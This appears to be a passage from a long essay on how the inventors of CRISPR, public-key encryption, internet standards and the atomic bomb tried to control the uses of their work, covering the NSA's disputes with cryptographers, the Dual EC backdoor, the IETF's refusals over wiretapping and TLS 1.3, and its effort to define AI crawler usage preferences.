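Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur, takes a view closer to the safety-minded builder's. In August 2025 Tie launched an embryo-editing company, deliberately named Manhattan Project, and told NPR (2025) that it wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company later closed, and by March 2026 Tie had started another, Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Tie hopes to get around the federal restrictions by using state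 "Right to Try" laws, which give seriously ill patients access to unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. In October 2026 the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and a colleague called for enforceable international rules before anyone tries editing in the clinic (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

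A third company, Preventive, has closer ties to the inventors. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in Doudna's laboratory and started an earlier company, Mammoth Biosciences, with her, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Harrington says that Preventive is still doing preclinical research and wants to prevent severe diseases responsibly. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that the company has been looking at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates, because the FDA can't review its trials. Doudna's warnings evidently did not deter her former student, and the American ban may only persuade him to try elsewhere.

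## Releasing a technology so that no one can control it: the cryptographers

The academics who invented public-key encryption in the 1970s wanted ordinary people to be able to communicate without a government deciding who could read their messages. The spread of their technology helped them achieve this, whereas CRISPR's inventors couldn't stop strangers from using gene editing in ways the inventors opposed. The cryptographers largely succeeded, despite decades of resistance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

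The cryptographers were safety-minded only in a loose sense, because most of them feared surveillance more than encryption. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, quotes court testimony in which Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors, recalled expecting a world where people would have intimate relationships with others they had never met. Diffie worked on cryptography because he worried about privacy in that world.

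### How two strangers agree on a secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key in advance, perhaps by courier. Public-key encryption gives each person a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key unlocks it. Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford, published the idea in 1976, along with a way for two strangers to create a shared key while someone listens. In a toy version, Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23:

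| Step | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a secret number | 3 | 7 |
| Raise 5 to that power, divide by 23 and send the remainder | 5³ = 125, so Ann sends 10 | 5⁷ = 78,125, so Ben sends 17 |
| Raise the number received to the secret power, divide by 23 and keep the remainder | 17³ = 4,913, which leaves 14 | 10⁷ = 10,000,000, which leaves 14 |

Both now have the number 14, which they never sent. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17 must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. That is easy with numbers this small, but real systems can use primes more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to solve the problem at that size on an ordinary computer.

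Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered the same methods a few years earlier. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, so the first people to invent public-key encryption had no influence on who could use it. Ralph Merkle, then a student in California, was working on the problem independently. The idea would probably have become public fairly soon without Diffie and Hellman, as long as someone outside an intelligence agency found it.

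### A short key and a warning letter

Diffie and Hellman's first dispute with the government was over the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM cipher that the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. DES had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. According to O'Reilly's *Breaking DES*, Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in roughly a day. Each extra bit would have doubled the work, so a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long.

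Some critics suspected the NSA of weakening DES so that the agency could read encrypted messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design. Most scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

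They may have been right about that period, but the government kept the standard for much longer. In the mid-1990s the NSA was still defending 56-bit keys by estimating how long a Cray supercomputer would take to search them. Blaze and Diffie replied that a Cray was poorly suited to the job, and that even the NSA's figure of less than 453 days should reassure no one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Diffie and Hellman had correctly identified the weakness more than twenty years earlier, but the government replaced DES only after this public demonstration, in 2001.

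DES did help academic cryptographers in one way, by giving them a serious cipher to study when they had few. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the US standards agency NIST, includes the judgement that DES did more than anything else to galvanise the field of codebreaking.

The government also had ways to discourage publication. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its members' papers and discussions might break arms export rules. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone and that the government had not harassed anyone, but it admitted that the vague rules created uncertainty that was bad for scholarship. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work in their place because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

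In April 1978, the month the committee's report came out, the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had designed an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai had helped invent a voice scrambler. Neither could discuss his invention without risking prison. Both complained publicly, Davida's university backed him, and the government lifted the orders within months.

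The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida dissented, but many researchers cooperated. Like the biologists' moratorium, the arrangement depended on a small group agreeing to hold back, and it was easy to break. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox, a large government contractor, not to publish a paper by Merkle on new ciphers, and Xerox complied. But a copy reached John Gilmore, later a co-founder of the EFF, who posted it on the internet.

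### PGP and the Clipper chip

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. The Senate was considering a bill that urged companies to ensure the government could read their customers' communications, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before any such law passed. Friends put PGP online, and it soon spread to other countries.

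RSA Data Security and federal prosecutors both had legal power over PGP, but neither contained it. The company controlled the American patent on an encryption method PGP used, and it objected that Zimmermann had no licence. The patent made it harder for American companies to adopt PGP but had no force in most other countries. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over illegal exports and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges, though even a conviction wouldn't have removed the program from the computers of people who already had it.

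In 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public strong encryption with government access built in. Its Clipper chip would scramble telephone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. For each call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing the call's key, encrypted so that only the government could recover it. The receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum in that field was correct.

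Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that a user could defeat the system by trying random fields until one passed the check. The check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values, so finding a suitable field took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access. This undermined the only reason for the scheme, though it didn't help anyone eavesdrop.

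Clipper would probably have struggled anyway. Foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones whose keys the US government held, and almost 50,000 people signed a petition against the scheme. Rogaway lists the EFF and Privacy International, two campaign groups founded in 1990, among the advocates who helped defeat it. Blaze made it harder for officials to claim that the scheme worked, but campaigners and customers gave them reasons to drop it even if it had worked.

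### Courts and companies end the export controls

American rules still treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. Officials said he would need an arms export licence. With the EFF's help, Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that computer code is speech and that the government can't make people ask permission to publish it. A district judge agreed, as did two of the three judges on an appeals panel in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case therefore set no binding appeals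 court precedent, although another appeals court also decided in 2000 that code is protected speech.

The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies sell most strong encryption abroad after one government review. People could also post source code online if they notified officials. Software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. It is hard to say how much each pressure mattered. The cryptographers contributed by making the controls look pointless, since strong encryption was already available outside the United States.

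The old rules did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak encryption that companies had once added for export. A government's influence over a technology's design can evidently persist, unwanted, for fifteen years after the law is gone.

### What expertise could settle

Governments kept asking for access to encrypted data. In 1997 Blaze, Diffie and nine colleagues published a report on schemes in which someone keeps a spare key for the police. They argued that such schemes would be expensive and that the stored keys would attract thieves. They also doubted that anyone knew how to run a secure system for so many users, products and police forces.

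In 2015 most of the same people wrote in *Keys Under Doormats* that the problem had become worse. Many modern systems use a temporary key and then delete it, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. This property is called forward secrecy, and Diffie had helped to invent it. A company that guaranteed access to old messages would have to give up forward secrecy, and one that sold its products worldwide would also have to decide which governments to obey.

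These reports are good evidence that official schemes carry serious risks, and nobody has answered them with a detailed design that most specialists accept. But cryptographers have no special authority on how much risk a society should accept to catch criminals. Some experts have also sided with the government. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ suggested that companies could secretly add an investigator to a conversation without changing the encryption. Critics replied that users could then no longer trust a company to tell them who was listening.

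### Encryption for everyone

Zimmermann could not release PGP only to dissidents. Terrorists, drug traffickers and people who share images of child abuse can use the same encryption methods as journalists and banks. Criminals also use public-key encryption in ransomware, which can lock a victim's files with a public key so that only the criminals have the private key that unlocks them. After the attacks of September 2001, Zimmermann felt bad that terrorists might use PGP but thought its value to human rights outweighed this.

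Police can sometimes get round encryption by hacking a suspect's phone or persuading an informant to hand over messages. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016) argued that agencies can usually break into one person's device but can't afford to do it to everyone. At the time, the FBI was trying to make Apple help it open a dead terrorist's iPhone, but it dropped the case after paying someone else to do it. On this view, encryption makes mass surveillance much more expensive but leaves targeted surveillance possible. Many cryptographers probably wanted this result, but it does little for victims whose cases don't justify the expense.

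### Why diffusion worked for the cryptographers

Encryption spreads easily because it needs no rare materials and a programmer can write a working version from a published paper. It is also easy to strengthen, because adding a bit to a key requires almost no extra computation from the user but doubles the work of someone trying every key. And once banks and online shops relied on encryption, a government couldn't ban it without harming its own economy.

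But making encryption available didn't mean people would use it. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only a third managed it. Most people's use of encryption depended mainly on companies deciding to turn it on for them.

With end-to-end encrypted messaging, cryptographers and companies made this decision on a huge scale. The sender's device encrypts a message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so the company that carries it can't read it. Apple introduced it for iMessage in 2011. Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin developed the protocol behind the Signal app, which changes its keys constantly, and published it for others to use. In 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption by default for more than a billion people. Facebook Messenger began doing the same for personal chats in 2023.

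The cryptographers made strong encryption in WhatsApp possible by publishing their work, but WhatsApp's owners had to choose to use it. A company can later reverse that choice, but no one can undo a public release of code. Publication therefore let determined people use strong encryption, while most people's access to it depended on what companies chose to do.

### A weakened standard

Publishing a good method also doesn't protect people whose software uses a bad one. Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so computers need a source of random numbers. In 2006 the US standards agency approved a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted. It used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a curve. In simplified form, it multiplied a hidden number *r* by *Q* to produce its output, and by *P* to produce its next internal state.

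If the person who chose the points secretly knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they could multiply the output, *rQ*, by *d* to get *rP*, the next internal state. They could then predict the numbers that followed, including other people's keys.

In 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever designed the random number generator Dual EC could have built in a secret way to predict its output. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still kept Dual EC in its standard. In 2013, news organizations reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the generator. NIST advised against using it that year and later removed it from the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC its default generator, but RSA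 denied knowingly weakening its products.

The specialists had publicly identified the danger six years earlier but could not make the agency act. Dual EC also supports the warnings in *Keys Under Doormats*. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall code. Researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different point, which probably let a new party read traffic.

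### Whether cryptographers worked on the wrong problems

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, thinks his field deserves much less credit than its reputation suggests. In 2015 he said its inability to deal effectively with mass surveillance was a failure. He argued that cryptography "rearranges power", but that most academics treated it as a set of mathematical puzzles.

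Rogaway's best evidence comes from comparing two papers from the early 1980s. David Chaum described a way to hide who is writing to whom. The sender wraps an email in several layers of encryption, and each computer in a series removes one layer, waits for other messages and sends them on in a different order. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali rigorously defined what it means for encryption to be secure. By October 2015, other papers had cited Chaum's paper 4,481 times and Goldwasser and Micali's 3,818 times. But when Rogaway took the ten most-cited papers that built on each, he found that the two groups had no journal or conference in common. Most research on Chaum's problem took place outside mainstream cryptography.

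Rogaway rejects the explanation that Chaum's work was less rigorous. Researchers later defined and proved the security of such systems, and mainstream cryptographers readily accepted other problems that were harder to formalise. He thinks a better explanation, though not the only one, is that researchers in Chaum's tradition presented their papers as solutions to social and political problems.

The blog Computational Complexity suggests two other possible culprits, computer security as a whole or a failure to turn good research into products, but tends to agree with Rogaway. A commenter there thinks the problem is that academics produced so little worth turning into products. *Cryptography is not a science currently* (Carboni, 2015) disputes that cryptographers ignored the moral side of their work, arguing that they had known about it ever since Diffie and Hellman condemned the short DES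 key. This is true of Diffie and Hellman, but Rogaway praises them too, and his complaint is about the many academics who came later.

The spread of encrypted messaging soon after Rogaway's essay weakens his case a little. WhatsApp's default encryption protects the content of messages from the kind of bulk collection he feared, but it doesn't hide who is talking to whom, which was the problem Chaum set out to solve. The people who built the Signal protocol also came from outside the academic mainstream, as Rogaway would have predicted. Cryptographers as a whole seem to have gained little influence over surveillance by inventing the technology, compared with the few people who built usable tools or campaigned.

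### Apple, Europe and message scanning in 2026

Governments have increasingly turned from restricting encryption to pressuring the companies that provide it. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the files even under a court order. Britain secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, which required the company to remain able to access such files. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users.

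The original demand reached beyond Britain. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reports that the government did not limit it to UK users until it had lost the fight in 2025, and that Apple went back to court to challenge the narrower version. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the notice existed, after almost two years of official refusals to do so. It did not decide whether the notice was lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. The government said that such decisions should be made by elected politicians and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

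Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple therefore avoided weakening its product worldwide, but only by giving British customers less protection. Those customers can still encrypt their files with free software before uploading them. Most people won't, so a government can get much of what it wants without controlling the technology itself.

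In the European Union the dispute is about scanning messages for child sexual abuse. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal would have covered encrypted messages. Security researchers, including several who wrote the key access reports, had argued in 2021 that scanning messages on a phone before it encrypts them amounts to bulk interception. In July 2026 the EU adopted temporary rules that let companies scan voluntarily until April 2028 but exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

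Negotiators are still arguing over permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted content, which the Parliament had made a condition for discussing detection at all. The Parliament also wants searches limited to particular users and approved in advance, while at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known and new child abuse images and for adults grooming children.

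The agreement on encryption now looks less secure. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on people's devices. Breyer (2026), a long-standing campaigner against indiscriminate scanning, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had just urged the EU to abandon it. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove online abuse images, had told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a prompt agreement. Negotiators plan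 to meet again on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules and their exemption for encrypted messages will stay in force until April 2028.

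## Setting technical standards: the engineers of the IETF

Two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if both follow the same encryption rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of these rules, along with others for email, websites and internet calls. A feature its engineers leave out can be hard for anyone else to add, so they might seem to have more control over how their work is used than the cryptographers did. *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?* (Nottingham, 2023) describes such organisations as a kind of regulator, but unlike most regulators, the IETF can't punish anyone.

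### Rough consensus and running code

Engineers who had created several of the internet's core technologies formed the IETF in the 1980s, according to APNIC's *The Internet is for End Users* (2020). It has no formal members or votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, not as delegates of their employers. Someone writes a draft, others criticise it, and the group's chairs decide whether there is "rough consensus", which allows for some disagreement as long as the group has considered the objections. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without a count. Engineers also trust a design more once there is "running code", meaning that somebody has made it work.

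The IETF publishes the results as numbered documents called RFCs ("requests for comments"). Nobody has to follow them, since there are no "standards police", as Nottingham writes in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*. Companies usually comply because they want their products to work with other people's. A browser that followed its own rules couldn't open most websites. But this pressure disappears when one company runs both ends of a connection.

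### Refusing to build in surveillance

The IETF's technical work is led by the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on long-term design, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. During the disputes over the Clipper chip and export controls, the IAB and IESG (1996) jointly opposed short keys, export limits and schemes that give governments a spare key. They argued that if one country can break a system, unfriendly countries can break it too. Criminals could also evade a spare-key scheme by encrypting messages themselves before sending them through the approved system. In 2015, when the idea of spare keys returned, the IESG promoted the 1996 statement to a "best current practice", the IETF's label for its formal advice.

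Wiretapping was a harder question, because many countries already required telephone companies to help the police listen in, and telephone calls were moving to the internet. In 1999 engineers working on a standard for telephone equipment asked whether to include wiretapping features. The message that opened the debate, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, asked whether another organisation would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF could do it more securely. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few of them strongly supported the features and many opposed them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained.

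The IETF decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. IAB and IESG's *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000) gives mainly practical reasons. Laws differ between countries, and a secret way to listen makes a system more complicated and therefore less secure. The two groups took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong. They pointed out that the IETF doesn't deploy its protocols, so it can't make people use them only in moral or legal ways.

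Governments still got their wiretaps after the IETF refused to work on them. A 1994 American law required telephone companies to make their networks tappable, and in 2005 regulators extended it to broadband providers and many internet telephone services. The network equipment maker Cisco had published its own wiretapping design in 2004, with a note from the IESG explaining why such designs were a matter for individual companies. Fred Baker had helped write that design, and had chaired the IETF when it refused. In *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, Baker (2005) directed network operators to the design. The European standards body ETSI also wrote standards for handing intercepted traffic to police.

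The engineers were right about the danger of building wiretapping into networks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, hackers linked to China broke into American telephone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The IETF had kept wiretapping out of its own standards, but could not prevent network equipment from supporting it.

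### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. They showed that the agency was tapping communications lines and collecting records of who contacted whom on an enormous scale. Farrell, Badii and colleagues write in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* that engineers had known this was possible, but many had thought it too expensive to be practical.

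The IETF discussed the disclosures at a crowded meeting that November and, after more than 1,000 emails, approved a short statement, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). It defines pervasive monitoring as indiscriminate, very large-scale surveillance, and says that motives make no difference to the engineering, because a protocol can't block criminals while letting through a well-meaning government that uses the same techniques. Protocol designers must now be able to explain how they have considered such monitoring. The aim was to make it more expensive or easier to detect, since engineers couldn't hope to prevent it entirely.

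Working groups have often cited the statement to justify extra work on privacy. For example, a browser has to look up a website's address before it can open the site. These lookups used to travel unencrypted, so a network operator could see which sites a person visited. The IETF wrote standards for encrypting them, although some network operators still object that this makes it harder to protect children or help the police. Most email also travelled between mail servers unencrypted in 2013, but ten years later companies were encrypting more than 90% of it.

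Snowden didn't design any of these protocols, but his leak probably did more to change the IETF's priorities than years of warnings from its own engineers. The engineers still mattered because they knew what to fix and had an organisation ready to fix it.

They had much less effect on the NSA. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who helped journalists interpret the documents, doubts that the agency has become any less aggressive. Stephen Farrell thinks that after 2013 engineers did a lot right, but that they have done much worse at countering companies that collect people's data. The 2014 definition covers companies as well as governments, but Farrell says that engineers are generally less annoyed when the companies responsible are major employers of engineers. This is unusually direct testimony from an insider that an employer's interests can affect what experts object to.

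In 2020 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) said that the IETF should favour the internet's end users when their interests conflict with those of companies or governments. Nottingham, in *The Internet is for End Users*, admits that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users, so they need to consult users. This makes the principle hard to apply, because end users such as a parent and a political dissident may want opposite things from an encrypted service.

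### The banks and TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. Older versions let the two agree on a key using static RSA, which Cloudflare's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)* describes as the simpler of two options. The browser makes up a secret and encrypts it with the website's public key, and the website decrypts it with its private key. But a website may keep the same private key for years, and someone who records its traffic and later steals that key can read everything they recorded.

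The other option was the Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives forward secrecy if both computers choose new secret numbers for each connection and then delete them. Soon after the IETF began work on TLS 1.3 in 2014, engineers decided to remove static RSA.

Banks had relied on its weakness. They gave copies of their private keys to devices inside their own networks, which decrypted traffic to look for malware, fraud and stolen data. In September 2016, Kennedy asked the IETF to delay the new version on behalf of about 100 of the 150 largest American financial companies (*Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, 2016). Regulators also required these companies to store some employees' communications. Kennedy argued that the alternatives were worse. For example, a bank could put monitoring software on every computer, but that would be much more complicated, and a dishonest employee might disable it.

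The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied, "My view concerning your request: no". His reason, quoted in TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*, was that the group was trying to build a more secure internet, and he added that the banks were rather late. Other engineers suggested that banks could record the data on their own servers, where it was already decrypted.

Supporters of inspection spent more than a year proposing ways to allow it. A participant in the discussion *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* recalls that the IETF found no consensus even to start such work. CircleID's *Humming an Open Internet Demise in London* (2018) complains that many companies and organisations raised the alarm, but IETF activists treated the harm as "not our problem". The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without static RSA.

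The banks' side then got a standard from ETSI. ETSI (2018) argued that companies sometimes need to decrypt traffic when they control both ends of a connection, and that without a new option they might stay on older, less secure versions of TLS. Its variant keeps the Diffie-Hellman exchange but lets the server reuse its secret number. Suppose Ben, from the earlier example, is a bank's server that always chooses 7. When Ann sends 10, an inspection device that knows Ben's number can repeat his calculation and get their shared key, 14.

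Ann's browser can connect to such a server without any changes, as the IETF (2018) acknowledged, so the IETF had no technical means of stopping the variant. It objected mainly to the name, "Enterprise TLS", which people might confuse with TLS itself. ETSI changed the name, and its *Middlebox Security Protocol* (2019) calls the variant "Enterprise Transport Security".

The IETF's refusal still changed the default. An ordinary website that adopts TLS 1.3 gets forward secrecy unless someone deliberately removes it, whereas static RSA, which doesn't provide it, had been a normal option that a website could use without much thought. The IETF couldn't stop companies from inspecting their own traffic, but a company that wants to do this now has to arrange it itself.

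### How encryption reached most of the web

Mozilla's measurements show that fewer than a third of the pages opened in its Firefox browser were encrypted in early 2014. The share passed half in January 2017 and reached about 80% by 2020. TLS 1.3 also spread quickly, and by mid-2024 about 70% of the popular websites surveyed by the security company Qualys supported it. In July 2026, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) made this version compulsory for new IETF protocols that use TLS.

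Standards alone don't explain this rise, because websites could already use encryption in 2013. The certificates they needed, which prove that a website is genuine, were a nuisance to obtain and often cost money. In 2015 a nonprofit project called Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. The IETF standardised the project's method only afterwards.

Browser makers had even more power. When the IETF wrote HTTP/2, a faster way to load web pages, its engineers couldn't agree to make encryption compulsory, so the standard left it optional. The makers of Chrome and Firefox then supported HTTP/2 only on encrypted connections, so a website that wanted the extra speed had to encrypt. In 2018 Chrome also began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure".

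### A polite request to advertisers

Do Not Track was supposed to protect privacy in a different way, by having the browser send a short message with each request, asking the website not to track the user. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, set up a group in 2011 to define what the message meant.

Advertisers and privacy campaigners couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default, and advertisers objected that a default setting didn't express a user's choice. A leading advertising group left the talks the following year. Most websites ignored the signal, and in January 2019 the W3C closed the working group because too few companies had adopted it. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use it to help identify people.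 Firefox dropped it in 2025.

Browser makers had added the message, but it worked only if the companies that profited from tracking chose to obey it. Another signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically almost the same but has worked better, probably because California law requires many businesses to respect it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring this signal.

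### Open standards and a concentrated internet

Many internet engineers also wanted to keep a few companies from controlling the network. They designed email so that anyone could run a mail server and exchange messages with anyone else. That is still possible, but defending a server against junk mail has become so complicated that most people leave it to a large provider. If a large provider marks a small server's messages as junk, the server's owner can do little about it.

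The IETF's chat standard, XMPP, lets users of different services talk to each other. Many of the largest services that used it never turned this feature on, so their users could message only people on the same service. Nottingham concludes that open standards may be necessary to prevent concentration but can't do so alone. Refusing to approve a protocol wouldn't help much either, because companies can build closed services on almost any existing protocol. He sees more promise in laws that require services to work together, if engineers help write the technical rules.

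| Decision | Who had to cooperate | Cost of ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing static RSA from TLS 1.3 | Makers of browsers and server software | Connections to ordinary browsers fail | It disappeared from TLS 1.3, though ETSI offered a way round it |
| Leaving out wiretapping | Equipment makers and telephone companies | Almost none, while obeying could break the law | Companies built it separately |
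| Do Not Track | Advertisers and websites | Almost none | Most ignored it |
| Open chat between services | Large chat companies | Almost none, and they kept their users | Many stayed closed |

A standard therefore seems to govern how a technology is used when a few large companies adopt it and others would lose something they need by ignoring it. This is awkward for engineers who dislike market concentration. Encryption spread so fast partly because a handful of companies make the browsers nearly everyone uses. With hundreds of popular browsers, a website could have ignored the strict ones and lost few visitors.

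### Telling AI companies what they may use

The IETF is trying to let publishers say how AI companies may use their work. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to avoid. But the file covers only which pages a crawler may collect, not what the crawler's owner may do with them. A newspaper may want its articles to appear in search results but not be used to train models.

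In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group to create a shared vocabulary for such preferences and a way to attach them to web pages. It hoped to finish by September. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reported reasonable agreement on the vocabulary after a meeting in July, with two issues left to settle.

The agreement collapsed when the chairs asked for final comments. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes the main objection, which was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their work, as do translation and accessibility tools, so a publisher who refused "AI" might refuse far more than they intended. The group's editors then proposed three categories based on purpose:

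- **Foundation model production:** training or fine-tuning a general-purpose model.
- **AI output:** using the work to help generate an answer for a user.
- **Search:** showing only word-for-word extracts, with a link to the source.

This proposal didn't settle the matter. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), the group had removed many of the contentious terms by March 2026 but made little progress between meetings. The companion draft on attaching preferences to web pages had expired by late July (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*). The latest version of the vocabulary, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), was still a draft when it came out on 19 August, almost a year after the original deadline.

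A finished standard would meet only part of the condition. A few large companies train the best-known models, so their cooperation would cover a lot of use. But a company that ignored a publisher's preference would still get the articles, much as advertisers could keep tracking people who had asked them not to. Smaller developers could also collect pages without identifying themselves, or get copies from someone else.

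Others could make the signal harder for AI companies to ignore. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, already blocks AI crawlers for many customers. EU copyright law lets companies copy online works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, for instance in machine-readable form. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to obeying robots.txt. If European regulators or courts accept the IETF's vocabulary as a valid way to reserve rights, a company that ignores it could face a lawsuit. The engineers would then have written the rule's wording, but they would depend on the law to make AI companies follow it.

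## Handing the technology to the state: the atomic scientists

Internet engineers have often needed a government to make companies follow their rules. The scientists who developed the atomic bomb had government support from early in the Second World War. The US government paid for most of the work, owned the result and decided how to use it. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs. When that fear faded, some tried to influence what their own side did.

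An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which physicists call fission, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons. If two of those neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of splits doubles every round, and about 80 rounds would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. If, on average, fewer than one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction dies out. The number of neutrons released by each fission was therefore dangerous information, and in 1939 Leo Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing it.

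### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew about fission. The British Admiralty took over his secret patent, but he probably didn't expect the patent to stop Germany. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard wanted British officials to notice the idea and pay for research. They had little reason to, because the patent assumed a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody had observed. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) thinks owning the patent might have given Britain some control if the technology had developed slowly, but that patent law was irrelevant in wartime.

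Szilard also proposed, in 1935, that physicists keep dangerous results among themselves, but leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and disliked secrecy. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried again in New York in January 1939, when news of fission arrived. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" By mid-March, Szilard and Fermi had both found that fission releases neutrons, probably about two each time. Germany had just invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller wanted to keep the results secret. Fermi was outvoted and agreed to delay publication.

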